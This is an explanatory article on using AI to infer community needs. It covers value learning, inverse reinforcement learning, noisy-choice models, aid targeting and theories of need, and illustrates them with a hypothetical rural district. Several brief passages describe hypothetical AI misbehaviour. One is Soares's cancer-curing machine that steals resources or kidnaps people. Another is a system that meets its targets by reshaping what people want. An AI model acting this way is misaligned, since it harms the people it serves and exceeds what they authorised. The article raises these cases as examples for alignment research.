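# Inferring What Communities Need with AI: Methods and Evidence

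## What it means for a machine to infer a community's needs

Inferring a community's needs with AI means using data about a group of people to estimate what they must have to avoid serious harm. The group may share a place, a culture or an institution. The data may be records of what its members do, their survey answers, or facts about where they live, such as rainfall and the distance to a road. Researchers in two fields work on parts of the problem. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call their part value learning. Development economists work on targeting, which means deciding which households or villages should get aid when there isn't enough for all of them.

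A rural district might be able to pay for a water point, a clinic or cash grants to households, but not all three. Its officials might want a computer system to work out which of these the villages need most. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it or ask for it. A preference is a person's ranking of options, shown by what they choose or say. Residents may disagree with one another, and their preferences may differ from their needs, as when a whole village prefers cash even though the stream it drinks from carries cholera.

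### The steps of the task

The job runs through six steps: choose a target variable, collect evidence, fit a model, combine people, act, and check.

No algorithm makes the opening choice. Officials must pick the target variable, the measured quantity that the model will learn to predict. Since they cannot measure need directly, they settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it: household consumption, perhaps, or child deaths, or hours a day spent fetching water. Each tilts the answer. A model of consumption will favour cash grants, and it has no way to register a village with decent incomes and a poisoned well. (What ought to count as a need in the first place is a question on which philosophers and economists hold rival theories.)

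The main problem with evidence is what it leaves out. Phone records omit people without phones, and a survey team that travels by car will miss villages the road does not reach. Fitting a model means finding a rule that links the evidence to the target, and the risk is that the rule holds only in the data at hand. Soares (2015) retells an old parable about this in *The Value Learning Problem*. A classifier learned to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on the pictures its makers had held back for testing, but badly on new ones. The makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. A district would make the same mistake if it surveyed the villages short of water in the dry season and the others after the rains.

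The officials then need an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences or needs into one decision. Even majority vote can leave the few households with a chronically ill child without a clinic year after year. Acting on a correct estimate can also fail, because the pump breaks or no nurse will move to the new clinic. Checking fails when the check misses the same things as the model. Soares makes this point about values in general. If the training data omit something that matters, the tests will probably omit it too, because the same people put both together with the same assumptions.

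### Value learning and where it came from

Value learning means having an AI system learn what to aim for from evidence about people, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The argument for it is that fixed goals can go badly wrong. Soares imagines a very capable machine with the goal of curing cancer, and points out that nothing in the goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Programmers cannot list everything that such a goal leaves out. But they can train a system to recognise cats in videos from examples, even though they cannot write a rule for doing so, and Soares asks whether a similar indirect approach would work for goals.

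The idea has more than one origin. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inferring goals from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) and has returned to it ever since. The *value learning* entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, lists several proposals from about 2004 to 2010 for building human values into a general AI, and credits value learning to Daniel Dewey. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that an agent built to maximise rewards will often conflict with people, because its goal is to maximise reward and theirs is not. He instead defined "value learners", agents that start without knowing which utility function they should serve (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are), weigh the candidate functions by their probability given the evidence, and act on the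 result.

Dewey added the condition that someone must first tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty in the district. A woman who walks three hours for water might badly need a closer water point, or she might be avoiding a nearer pump because it belongs to a family she has quarrelled with. The designers have to decide how such facts count as evidence of need before any learning starts.

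*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) recasts the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are scored by the human's reward function, which rates how good each situation or outcome is with a number. The robot does not know this function at the start, so the human has a reason to teach it and it has a reason to ask. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls these "assistance games" and derives them from three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it begins uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

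Russell argues that uncertainty about needs helps because it changes what a machine does, but only when more evidence can still arrive. Suppose the district's system gives a 60 per cent chance that a village most needs water and a 40 per cent chance that it most needs a clinic, and that the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. If nobody can find out more, the system should recommend water, for an expected value of 6. If a surveyor can settle the matter, and sending her reduces that value by 1, sending her first is worth 9, which gives the system a reason to ask that a system with a fixed goal doesn't have.

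Most of this work was theoretical, and much of it still is. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) say they know of no proposal that solves all of Soares's problem. They describe a field that divides the problem into identifying which values matter in a setting, estimating how people rank those values, and aggregating the rankings. They tried their own method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

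### Three ways to learn from data

Supervised prediction is the simplest kind of inference. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes it as giving an algorithm labelled examples, from which it produces a rule for labelling new ones. For example, surveyors might measure household consumption in 50 of a district's villages. An analyst then fits a model relating consumption to data available for every village, such as roof materials and distance to the nearest road, and uses it to estimate consumption in the other villages. The method works only if someone has measured the target, in this case consumption, somewhere. It reflects what residents want only if the target or the other data include that information.

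Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and finds good actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the process by assuming that the observed actions were optimal and finding a reward function that would make them so. For example, if women in a village pass a nearby stream every morning to reach a distant pump, a reward function that explains their route might value clean water more than avoiding the extra hour of walking. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that scores every outcome alike fits any behaviour at all. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that scored the observed behaviour as far as possible above the alternatives. This yields a single answer but doesn't show that it is the true one. Inferring needs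 from choices also has other substantial limits.

In preference learning, an interviewer offers a resident two options, notes which she picks, and repeats this with other pairs and other residents. An algorithm then fits a reward function that scores the chosen options above the rejected ones. The output has the same form as in IRL, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat some of these methods as an alternative to it. Comparisons have a clear advantage for the district because they can cover things that do not exist yet, such as an unbuilt clinic, whose use nobody can observe. However, a resident gives up nothing by answering a question about an imaginary clinic, whereas walking to the pump takes an hour of her time.

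### The noisy-choice model

People do not pick their best option every time. They misjudge, or they are tired, or they misheard the question. The usual way to allow for this is the noisy-choice model, which assumes that better options are chosen more often. If u(a) is the utility of option a, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(β u(a)):

P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / [sum of exp(β u(b)) over every option b on offer]

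The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. With only two options the formula reduces to

P(a rather than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [u(a) − u(b)]))

which, with β equal to 1, is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for learning from pairwise comparisons.

Suppose a resident's utility is 2 for a water point and 1 for a clinic. With β = 1, she picks the water point with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. With β = 3, the probability is 0.95. An analyst works backward from the choices. If 73 out of 100 residents choose the water point, then β times the difference in utility must be the logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99. The analyst can infer only that product, because a large difference in utility with careless choosers (low β) gives the same result as a small difference with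 careful ones (high β).

The same figure might come from 100 people who all lean moderately towards water, or from 73 who will always want water and 27 who will always want a clinic. These villages call for different decisions, but telling them apart requires several answers from each person.

### One person, a group, and what the group needs

Much of the theory focuses on one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has a single human in it, and Soares writes mostly about a system's operators, the people who run it. This is too narrow for the district, where the operators are the officials. A system could learn the officials' goals perfectly and still learn nothing about the villages. Soares saw a moral hazard in machines that serve a small group of operators. He thought a powerful system should act for all of humanity, but left open how to settle conflicting preferences and whether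 children count. Russell also lists decisions that affect more than one person among the open problems.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen nine times between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the choices reflected three values (saving time, saving money and comfort) and described a value system as a set of weights on the three. They modelled a society as sharing one understanding of what each value means, with a different set of weights for each group that ranks the values differently. Their algorithm alternates between assigning each traveller to the set of weights that fits best and refitting each set to its travellers.

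A single set of weights for everybody matched 80.7 per cent of choices on average. Using separate weights for two groups raised this to 81.5 per cent, and for three groups to 84.5 per cent. In the three-group version, about 262 travellers cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost. The gain was modest, and the number of groups was partly a judgement call, since two groups scored highest on the researchers' own index, which trades fit against how distinct the groups are. The split has some independent support, because the group that put time first contained more than twice the average share of business travellers, even though the algorithm was not given the purpose of anyone's trip.

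Shared values are still not needs. The travellers who put cost first had household incomes about 9 per cent below the average, and nearly twice the usual share of them were out shopping. Nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a traveller couldn't afford the faster train or had a free afternoon. Russell does not address this problem. He starts from a manifesto that calls for technology to follow human "values and needs", but his objective mentions only preferences. That substitution may do little harm in a household robot, but it could be fatal in the district. Residents cannot taste arsenic in a well, so it will show up in a laboratory test of the water but not in their choices.

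### Prediction, need and benefit

People who say a system "works" may mean that it can predict the measured quantity, that this quantity tracks need, or that people fare better when someone acts on the prediction.

The question about prediction is the cheapest of the three to answer, because researchers can use data they already hold, hiding some villages' results from the model and comparing its estimates with the truth. The Swiss figure of 84.5 per cent measures this kind of accuracy, in this case how well the weights reproduce the travellers' stated choices. To learn whether consumption tracks need, the district would have to compare it with something closer to harm, such as illness or hunger, in the same households. The match can also weaken later, once people know that money depends on the measure (Goodhart's law). To learn whether anyone is better off, the district must act in some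 villages, carry on as before in comparable ones, and return to both after a year or two. Russell's *If We Succeed* defines success by "the real-world consequences of deploying the system", which a model's accuracy does not establish.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A model might identify the poorest villages without error in a district where those villages have no one to maintain a pump, so a water point would do more good elsewhere. Conversely, if cash helps nearly every household that receives it, a grants programme will do good even if its model picks villages no better than a lottery would. Someone who evaluated only the recipients would then wrongly credit the model for the benefit.

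## Deciding what counts as a need

Philosophers and economists agree that a starving child is in need, but they disagree about many of the questions a district has to settle before it picks a target variable, such as whether a village can need a clinic if it would rather have something else.

### What makes something a need

People use the word "need" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the examples of a Ferrari that needs new leather seats and an arsonist who needs a match. These needs are instrumental, meaning that A needs X to get Y, so the case for providing X is only as good as the case for Y. The political theorist Brian Barry thought all needs were instrumental and the only interesting questions were about the ends. The philosopher David Wiggins disagreed, in work that includes his essay "Claims of Need". He argued that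 the word sometimes already implies a purpose. In this categorical sense, a person needs something if she will suffer harm without it, and it would be odd to ask why she wants to avoid the harm.

Wiggins also sorted needs by how grave the harm would be, how urgently someone must act to prevent it, whether the need is entrenched (nothing can make it go away) and whether something else would do instead. He called a need vital if the harm is grave, the need is entrenched and hardly anything else would do. Clean water meets all these conditions, but a borehole does not, because a filter or a piped supply might serve just as well.

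Everyone needs food, but only people who are short of it have a claim on the district, so a model should predict the shortfall. If a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500, her unmet need is 500. Need is harder to define when harm is only possible. Most children who miss a measles vaccination this year will not catch measles this year, so it isn't strictly true that each of them will suffer harm without it. Colton, in *To Have a Need*, argues that people also need whatever is required to reduce danger, and offers a probabilistic definition. That definition suits a statistical model, which may be able to estimate how much a vaccine or a flood bank lowers the chance of serious harm, but can rarely identify the households that would have suffered it.

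Need differs from preference, demand and happiness. A farmer who feels well but has dangerously high blood pressure needs medicine, because without it he may have a stroke. He would rather have a new hoe, since he does not know that he is ill. Wiggins pointed out that what a person wants depends on what he believes, while what he needs depends on how things are. The farmer may also be happy without the medicine. He adds nothing to demand for it, meaning the amount people are willing and able to buy at its price, and he would still add nothing if he learned of his illness but had no money.

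### Shared needs and local satisfiers

What people say they need varies widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of members of a Bedouin tribe who ask for camels, pita bread and good copies of the Koran, and young New Yorkers who ask for internet access and mass transit. If all of these are needs, no single list will fit both groups, and a model trained on one group could predict little about the other's needs.

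In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough asked what a person must have to take part in any form of life. They identified physical health and autonomy (the mental competence to deliberate and choose) as the two basic needs. Under these they placed intermediate needs that social science connects to health and autonomy, including clean water, protective housing, health care, security in childhood, economic security and safe childbearing. They also suggested ways to measure whether people's needs are met. A builder could use these measures as target variables and justify them by the basic needs they serve.

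The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef separated needs from satisfiers, the things that meet them in a given place. He held that fundamental needs are few and the same in all cultures and historical periods, and that only the satisfiers change. He listed nine needs (subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom) and counted even food and shelter as satisfiers of the need for subsistence. One satisfier can meet several needs, as breastfeeding does for a baby's subsistence, protection and affection. A need may also require several satisfiers. According to *Understanding Max-Neef's Model of Human Needs as a Practical Toolkit* (2023), his scheme remains in wide use partly because it comes with a method that groups can use to work out which satisfiers they lack.

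This split explains how communities can share a need and ask for different things. Suppose a hill village asks for a footbridge because a river separates it from the nearest clinic, and a lowland village asks for a nurse because its clinic has no staff. Both lack health care. A model trained on requests would find two different needs, while one trained on access to health care would find the same need in both villages but would not identify what to provide. The district therefore has to estimate both the need and the satisfier, which call for different evidence. It can compare shortfalls in health care across all its villages, since everyone needs health care, but which satisfier would work in the hill village depends on facts that its residents know best.

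The claim that needs are universal is closer to an assumption than a finding. Max-Neef and his co-authors admitted that there was too little evidence to be certain of it. Soper argued in *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay with the same title as Doyal and Gough's book, that the more a theory confines itself to basic goals, the less it will offend people who think needs are relative to a culture, but the less it can help anyone make policy. Few people object to "health" as a universal need, but many more would object to an official who decided that "appropriate education" meant school for every girl until she was 16. Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs are specific enough to be useful to a model-builder, but that also makes them open to dispute.

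### Four candidate targets

There are four main candidates for the target variable.

The first is satisfied preferences. On this view, a community does well to the extent that its members get what they rank highest. This respects residents' own judgement and picks up local priorities that no official would have thought of. But preferences can rest on false beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who counts only satisfied desires has no principled reason to treat a need differently from a strong desire.

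Another candidate is reported life satisfaction, which surveyors measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, say from 0 to 10. The answer can reflect anything that matters to the person, including friendship and dignity, which lists of goods tend to omit. However, a village average of 4 does not show whether the village lacks water, work or peace. People in different cultures may also use the scale differently.

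Capabilities are what a person is really able to do and be, such as eating enough or walking home safely. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea, which displaced basic needs as a guide to development policy in the late 1980s. It appeals because people benefit differently from the same goods. Sen criticized John Rawls's theory of justice on these grounds, arguing that a disabled person may have very different needs from someone with the same income and other basic goods. The idea also allows for choice by distinguishing a woman who fasts for religious reasons from one who has no food. However, a survey can record what people ate far more easily than what they could have eaten, and someone has to decide which capabilities matter.

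Material deprivation is the easiest of the four for an outsider to check. Surveyors can add up what a household consumes, combine its possessions into an asset index, or measure multidimensional poverty by counting how many items it lacks from a list that might include safe water, schooling and a solid floor. All three measures depend on somebody's choice of items and weights, though not on mood. For example, if an index has five equally weighted items and classes a household as poor when it lacks at least two, a household that lacks only safe water does not count as poor, however dangerous its water is. The target that a model can predict most easily may also not be the one closest to need.

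### Four hard cases

All the candidate definitions would count a family with no food, no money and no hope as in need. The table shows what each definition would probably imply in cases where they differ.

| Case | Satisfied preferences | Life satisfaction | Capabilities | Material deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A widow has got used to hunger and says she is content | Little need | Little need | Serious need | Serious need |
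| A man drinks compulsively | He needs more drink | Some need, if he reports that he is unhappy | He needs to regain control | No need until the money runs out |
| A poor family buys a television before more food | The television came first | Depends on how much they enjoy it | They still cannot eat enough | Consumption is still low, but an asset index may rise |
| A village ranks a funeral fund above a clinic | Build up the fund | Unclear | Probably the clinic | Probably the clinic |

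The widow's case is the standard objection to trusting either preferences or reports of happiness. Sen and Nussbaum observed that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) brings this point into the debate about AI. The widow may really have stopped wanting meat, because wanting it was painful and useless. If the district used contentment to decide who needed aid, it would tend to give least to the people who had gone without for longest. But not every contented poor person has adapted to deprivation, since some people live simply by choice. The district can check whether people in similar villages start to want better food or medical care once they have seen them within reach. If they do, adaptation becomes the more likely explanation.

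The drinker is a problem for theories of need as well as for preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished needs that come from a desire a person could give up, needs that come from a desire he cannot give up, and needs that have nothing to do with desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt thought that going without what he needs harms a person only in the last two cases, so on his account an addict's craving has some moral weight. It helps to ask, as Wiggins does, whether a need is entrenched and whether something else could meet it. Sudden withdrawal from alcohol can be dangerous, so the man may need a drink tonight, but treatment could end that need, and over the next year he needs treatment. A model trained only on his purchases would not distinguish the two needs.

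The family that bought a television instead of more food looks irrational only to someone who assumes that more food would have been better for them. If they already eat enough to stay healthy, spending a little on something that makes the evenings bearable may be a good choice. If the children are stunted, they still need more food, and they may have had no say in the purchase. Asset indices can also mislead, because a family that spends its food money on a television will score as less poor on an index that counts televisions.

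The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists televisions, refrigeration and central heating among the things that people once merely wanted and now widely regard as needs. A sceptic can say that a need is just a desire that society has come to expect to see satisfied. David Miller, a political theorist, replied that some needs do vary between societies. He thought that a person suffers harm if she cannot live a minimally decent life in her society. On this view, food is a need everywhere, while literacy is a need in any technologically advanced society. Miller's view is reasonable, but officials must still decide what a minimally decent life requires in a particular district, which they cannot work out from a national poverty line.

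The funeral fund is the most instructive of these cases because the village may know something that the officials do not. A single large funeral can put a family into debt for years, so the fund may be a form of insurance, and economic security is on Doyal and Gough's list of needs. David Braybrooke listed social acceptance and recognition as a basic need, and a family that cannot bury its dead properly may lose both. Or the villagers may have ranked the clinic lower because they expect that no nurse will ever come to it. A child with malaria still needs treatment, whatever the village ranks first. The ranking is good evidence that the fund meets a need, but because it is poor evidence that the village doesn't need a clinic, it makes sense to ask residents why they chose as they did.

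Material deprivation and capabilities work better than the other targets in the widow's case. In the funeral fund case, material deprivation works badly, and the residents' own ranking is the most informative. A district could reasonably train its model on a short list of serious deprivations and let residents rank the ways of addressing them, but officials would still be using a list that residents did not write.

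### The charge of paternalism

Critics say that aid based on need treats adults like children. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To act on needs, an outside body must decide what people need.
2. Where its view differs from theirs, it will act on its own view.
3. Adults usually know better than outsiders what is good for them, and are entitled to decide even when they don't.
4. So a system that acts on inferred needs will often make people worse off, and will wrong them even when it helps.

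The philosopher James Griffin described a group of scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment. Exercise promotes health, so the equipment looks like a need, while the library serves only the aims of people who happen to be scholars. Griffin thought it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to provide the equipment when the scholars understand the choice and value the library more. The example works well against the idea that any need outranks any preference. It is less effective against Wiggins, who reserved special weight for needs that cause grave harm if unmet, because scholars who can go for a walk will not be gravely harmed by going without the equipment.

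The decision about what counts as a need does not have to be left to an outside body. Braybrooke, and Doyal and Gough, both wanted the people in need to help decide what the needs are and how to meet them. Residents can also do this with a machine-learning system if they help choose the target variable before training starts. Taking part is harder after training, because few residents will be able to tell what the model has learned.

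Estimating a need also doesn't commit anyone to imposing a remedy. If a laboratory finds arsenic in a well, the district can tell the residents, offer them a filter and leave them free to refuse it. Cash grants leave even more to the household. But some remedies, such as a clinic, can't be divided among households, and when the budget covers only one project, somebody has to choose on behalf of people who disagree. The critic's answer that individuals should decide for themselves doesn't remove the need for that choice.

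Adults usually know how to meet their own needs but are often unaware of hidden dangers, so it is fair to intervene for the farmer with high blood pressure but not over the funeral fund. One proposal is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this as a partial solution, because what people want can change, for example as they adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, without their becoming better or worse informed. The proposal also invites abuse, since officials can always say that an informed villager would agree with them. A stricter rule would discount a choice only if separate evidence showed that the person misunderstood the options or was not in control of himself. Disagreement with the officials would not count as evidence. The district would then give the drinker's choices less weight, but it would not discount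 the family's choice of a television or the village's ranking unless it learned something new.

The premise, taken as a claim about what people are entitled to decide, is strong when an adult's choice affects only that adult. It is much weaker when a parent chooses for a child, or when a village meeting chooses for the one household with a sick member. Paternalism is therefore a serious objection to forcing help on people, but a weak objection to finding out who is at risk.

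### The worst off and those who gain most

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues asked whether the most deprived households benefit most from help, or whether the poorest sometimes lack what they would need to benefit. A family with land and a healthy adult might use a grant to start a business, while a family with neither might eat better for a few months and then be as poor as before.

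They studied a cash transfer programme run by a non-governmental organisation in Kenya. Their models had two jobs. One was to predict deprivation from a household's characteristics, as an ordinary proxy means test does. (A proxy means test estimates consumption from visible facts such as roof material and family size.) The other was to predict how much the household would gain from cash, which statisticians write as a conditional average treatment effect:

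τ(x) = average of [outcome with cash − outcome without cash] for households with characteristics x

Nobody can observe the same household with and without the grant, so researchers have to estimate the grant's effect, τ, by comparing similar households that did and did not receive one. The team used generalised random forests, which combine many decision trees to find groups of households that respond differently to the grant.

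In the published version of their study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) found that, under standard ways of adding up people's welfare, targeting households on deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were "extremely redistributive". This implies that the most deprived households were not generally the ones that gained most.

A small example shows what "redistributive" means here. Suppose a grant would raise household A's monthly consumption from 100 to 120 and household B's from 150 to 190. A is poorer and B gains more. A common way to weigh the two is to score a household's consumption c as

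W(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or log c when ρ = 1

where a higher ρ (rho) gives more weight to the poor. At ρ = 0 only the amounts matter, and B's gain of 40 beats A's gain of 20. At ρ = 1 the planner cares about proportional gains, and B still wins by 0.24 to 0.18. At ρ = 2 the grant should go to A. The ranking flips at about ρ = 1.6. No amount of data about A and B can tell the district which ρ to use.

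The Kenyan result comes from one programme in one country, and it depends partly on the method. In an earlier working paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) made a stronger claim, that targeting on deprivation alone was generally unattractive even to a highly redistributive planner. They also warned that planners with simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions. The study also measured gains from cash, which is only one satisfier. A bedridden man may gain little from a grant and still have a severe need that a nurse could meet. If his predicted gain is small, the district should try a different kind of help before passing him over.

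### Preferences as the target in AI alignment

Much AI alignment research aims to satisfy people's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they prefer.

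Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the general approach preferentism and break it into four claims. The first is that people act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and the second is that rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. The team rejects all four, and several of its arguments bear directly on needs.

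People form preferences from reasons and values, and a record of choices leaves out the reasons. For example, the village's ranking of the funeral fund doesn't show whether residents ranked it as they did because they fear debt or because they distrust the clinic.

Preferences can also be incomplete. A person may have no preference between two options without thinking them equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the usual test for this. Suppose a resident cannot choose between a water point and a clinic and, asked on different days, picks each half the time. The officials then add a spare pump to the water point. She prefers this to the water point alone, but she still cannot choose between it and the clinic, and still picks each half the time. Under the noisy-choice model, in which better options are more likely to be chosen, an even split means equal utility.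 The clinic must then have the same utility as the water point both with and without the spare pump. But she prefers the water point with the pump, so no set of utilities fits. Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices of this kind, because giving every option a single score presupposes that any two options can be compared.

Another argument is that preferences change, and a system that aims to satisfy them can succeed by changing them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that judging a system by whether it satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. For example, a district that lowered its villages' expectations would score well by this standard.

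Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people an AI system affects should negotiate norms suited to its role, and that the system should follow them. Preferences would still be evidence about those norms. The researchers accept that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing between train routes, as the Swiss travellers did, fits that description fairly well, but choosing between a clinic and clean water does not.

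The best reply to this proposal is that it still leaves a role for preferences. In practice, a builder will find norms by asking people for judgements, which are hard to tell apart from preferences. That is largely true, but it still matters which question people are asked. The same person can give different answers to "Which project would you like?" and "Which of these households is in more danger?", and the second answer is much closer to an estimate of need.

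Norms can conflict, just as preferences can. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. If hospitals share organs over longer distances, very sick patients get better access wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers could rule out policies that did worse on every count. Among the rest, improving on one count meant losing on another, and the researchers left the choice to policy-makers. A district that replaced preferences with the norms "save the most lives" and "neglect no village" would face a similar choice.

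Disagreement is the most serious problem, because the district has one budget to spend even if its villages cannot agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that norms are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. The second claim is plausible, since villages that would never agree on whose project comes first might still agree that unsafe water matters more than a leaking meeting hall. Hypothetical agreement is less convincing, because someone has to work out what people would agree to. In the district that would again be the officials, which brings back the charge of paternalism. A real vote on the norms would avoid this, but it would make preferences decide what the system aims at. Residents could at least answer the question they were voting on. A woman who does not know that her well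 contains arsenic can still say whether fixing poisoned water should come before a new roof.

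## What behaviour can and cannot reveal

A district that has chosen a target still needs evidence, and some of it exists before the district asks people anything. Clinics keep registers, water committees know who pays, and phones record where their owners go. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour, is one way to turn such records into an estimate of what people want. IRL can be good at predicting what people will do next, but it is much less reliable for explaining why, which the district needs to know before it builds anything.

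### From choices to a reward function

An analyst who uses IRL begins by listing the situations people can be in and the actions open to them. She then counts how often people take each action in each situation. If villagers fell ill 500 times last year and went to the clinic on 100 of those occasions, she estimates a 20 per cent probability that a villager who falls ill will go. She can estimate the outcomes of each action in the same way, such as how often a clinic visit ends in recovery. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that with enough records these fractions approach the true probabilities.

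Next she needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their reward function. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most IRL methods use one of three. The simplest is that people always choose optimally. The second applies the noisy-choice model to all the reward an action brings, now and later. The third adds a bonus for varied behaviour, which favours plans that still work after a mistake. The paper's example is a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with changes, because they might miss a connection. The models usually include a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. If γ is 0.9 per month, a reward of 10 next month counts as 9 today.

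Finally, she searches for a reward function that would lead people to make the choices she observed if the behavioural model were right. Cao and colleagues trace this problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching a control system could work out what it was minimising.

### A clinic that one in five sick people visit

In one village, 20 per cent of the people who fall ill go to the clinic and the rest treat themselves at home. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, this means that villagers value going to the clinic log(80/20) = 1.386 units less than treating themselves at home.

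At least two explanations could produce that figure. The villagers may prefer home remedies by 1.386 units and not mind the journey. Or they may prefer the clinic by 2 units but dislike the journey by 3.386 units, which makes the whole trip 1.386 units worse than staying at home. Both explanations predict attendance of 20 per cent, so a million more entries in the register would measure attendance more precisely but would not help us tell which explanation is right.

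Now suppose the district runs a free bus to the clinic door, which removes the burden of the journey. Attendance stays at 20 per cent if people prefer home remedies, but rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88 per cent, if they prefer the clinic by 2 units. The explanations predict different attendance only once circumstances change, and a district deciding whether to pay for a bus needs to predict the effect of that change.

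The answer may lie in between, and the bus would help to find it. If attendance rose to 50 per cent, people would be indifferent between the clinic and home remedies, and the journey must have reduced the clinic's appeal by 1.386 units. Even then, attendance would measure villagers' preferences rather than their needs.

### Why so many reward functions fit

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that fits a given pattern of behaviour, on the assumption that the person chooses optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

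(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward for being in each situation. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward a person can expect from each situation if she keeps acting as she does now. P_π records where her usual actions lead, and P_a records where action a would lead. The condition requires that, in every situation, her usual action leads to prospects at least as good as those from any alternative. Each inequality excludes some reward functions, but generally a region of them remains.

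Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into a harmless kind, which they call representational, and an experimental kind. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations produce the same behaviour in any environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units differ. (The units do matter when someone adds up different people's rewards.) No data can rule out the function that scores every outcome alike either, and Amin and Singh call this representational too. Ambiguity is experimental when two reward functions really differ but both fit the behaviour seen so far, as at the clinic.

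People who choose noisily reveal more than people who choose optimally, because the frequency of each choice carries information as well as which choice is most common. It is still not enough. Cao and colleagues proved that, for someone who chooses noisily and looks ahead, every reward function that fits has the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v over the situations that a leads to]

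where P(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in situation s, and v(s) is how well off she expects to be from s onwards. Any v will do. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The choice frequencies supply 20 independent numbers, so ten remain free.

Suppose a visit to the clinic makes a sick villager well by next month, staying at home leaves her ill, and γ = 0.9. If being well next month is worth nothing extra to her, the formula implies that the visit itself is 1.386 units worse than a day at home. If being well is worth 10 units more than being ill, the visit must be 10.386 units worse. Her behaviour is the same whether she cares little about her health and mildly dislikes the clinic or cares a great deal and faces a huge obstacle.

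Skalse and Abate call a reward function partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set but not to a single member. They found that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity does no harm as long as analysts use the learned reward function in the environment where they learned it. A district that only wants to forecast next month's clinic visits can therefore use either explanation. They also proved that nobody can guarantee the learned reward function will carry over to a new environment. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change how they make decisions when policy changes, so patterns fitted under the old policy may fail under the new one.

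### Changing the circumstances

Amin and Singh proposed that the analyst choose several environments, observe the same person in each, and keep only the reward functions that fit what the person did in all of them. If she could redesign what every action leads to, a few experiments would identify the reward function up to its units, unless the person was indifferent between all outcomes. If she has only a fixed set of environments, she can do nearly as well as the best possible plan by always picking the one she expects to reveal the most. These results assume that the person behaves optimally in each environment.

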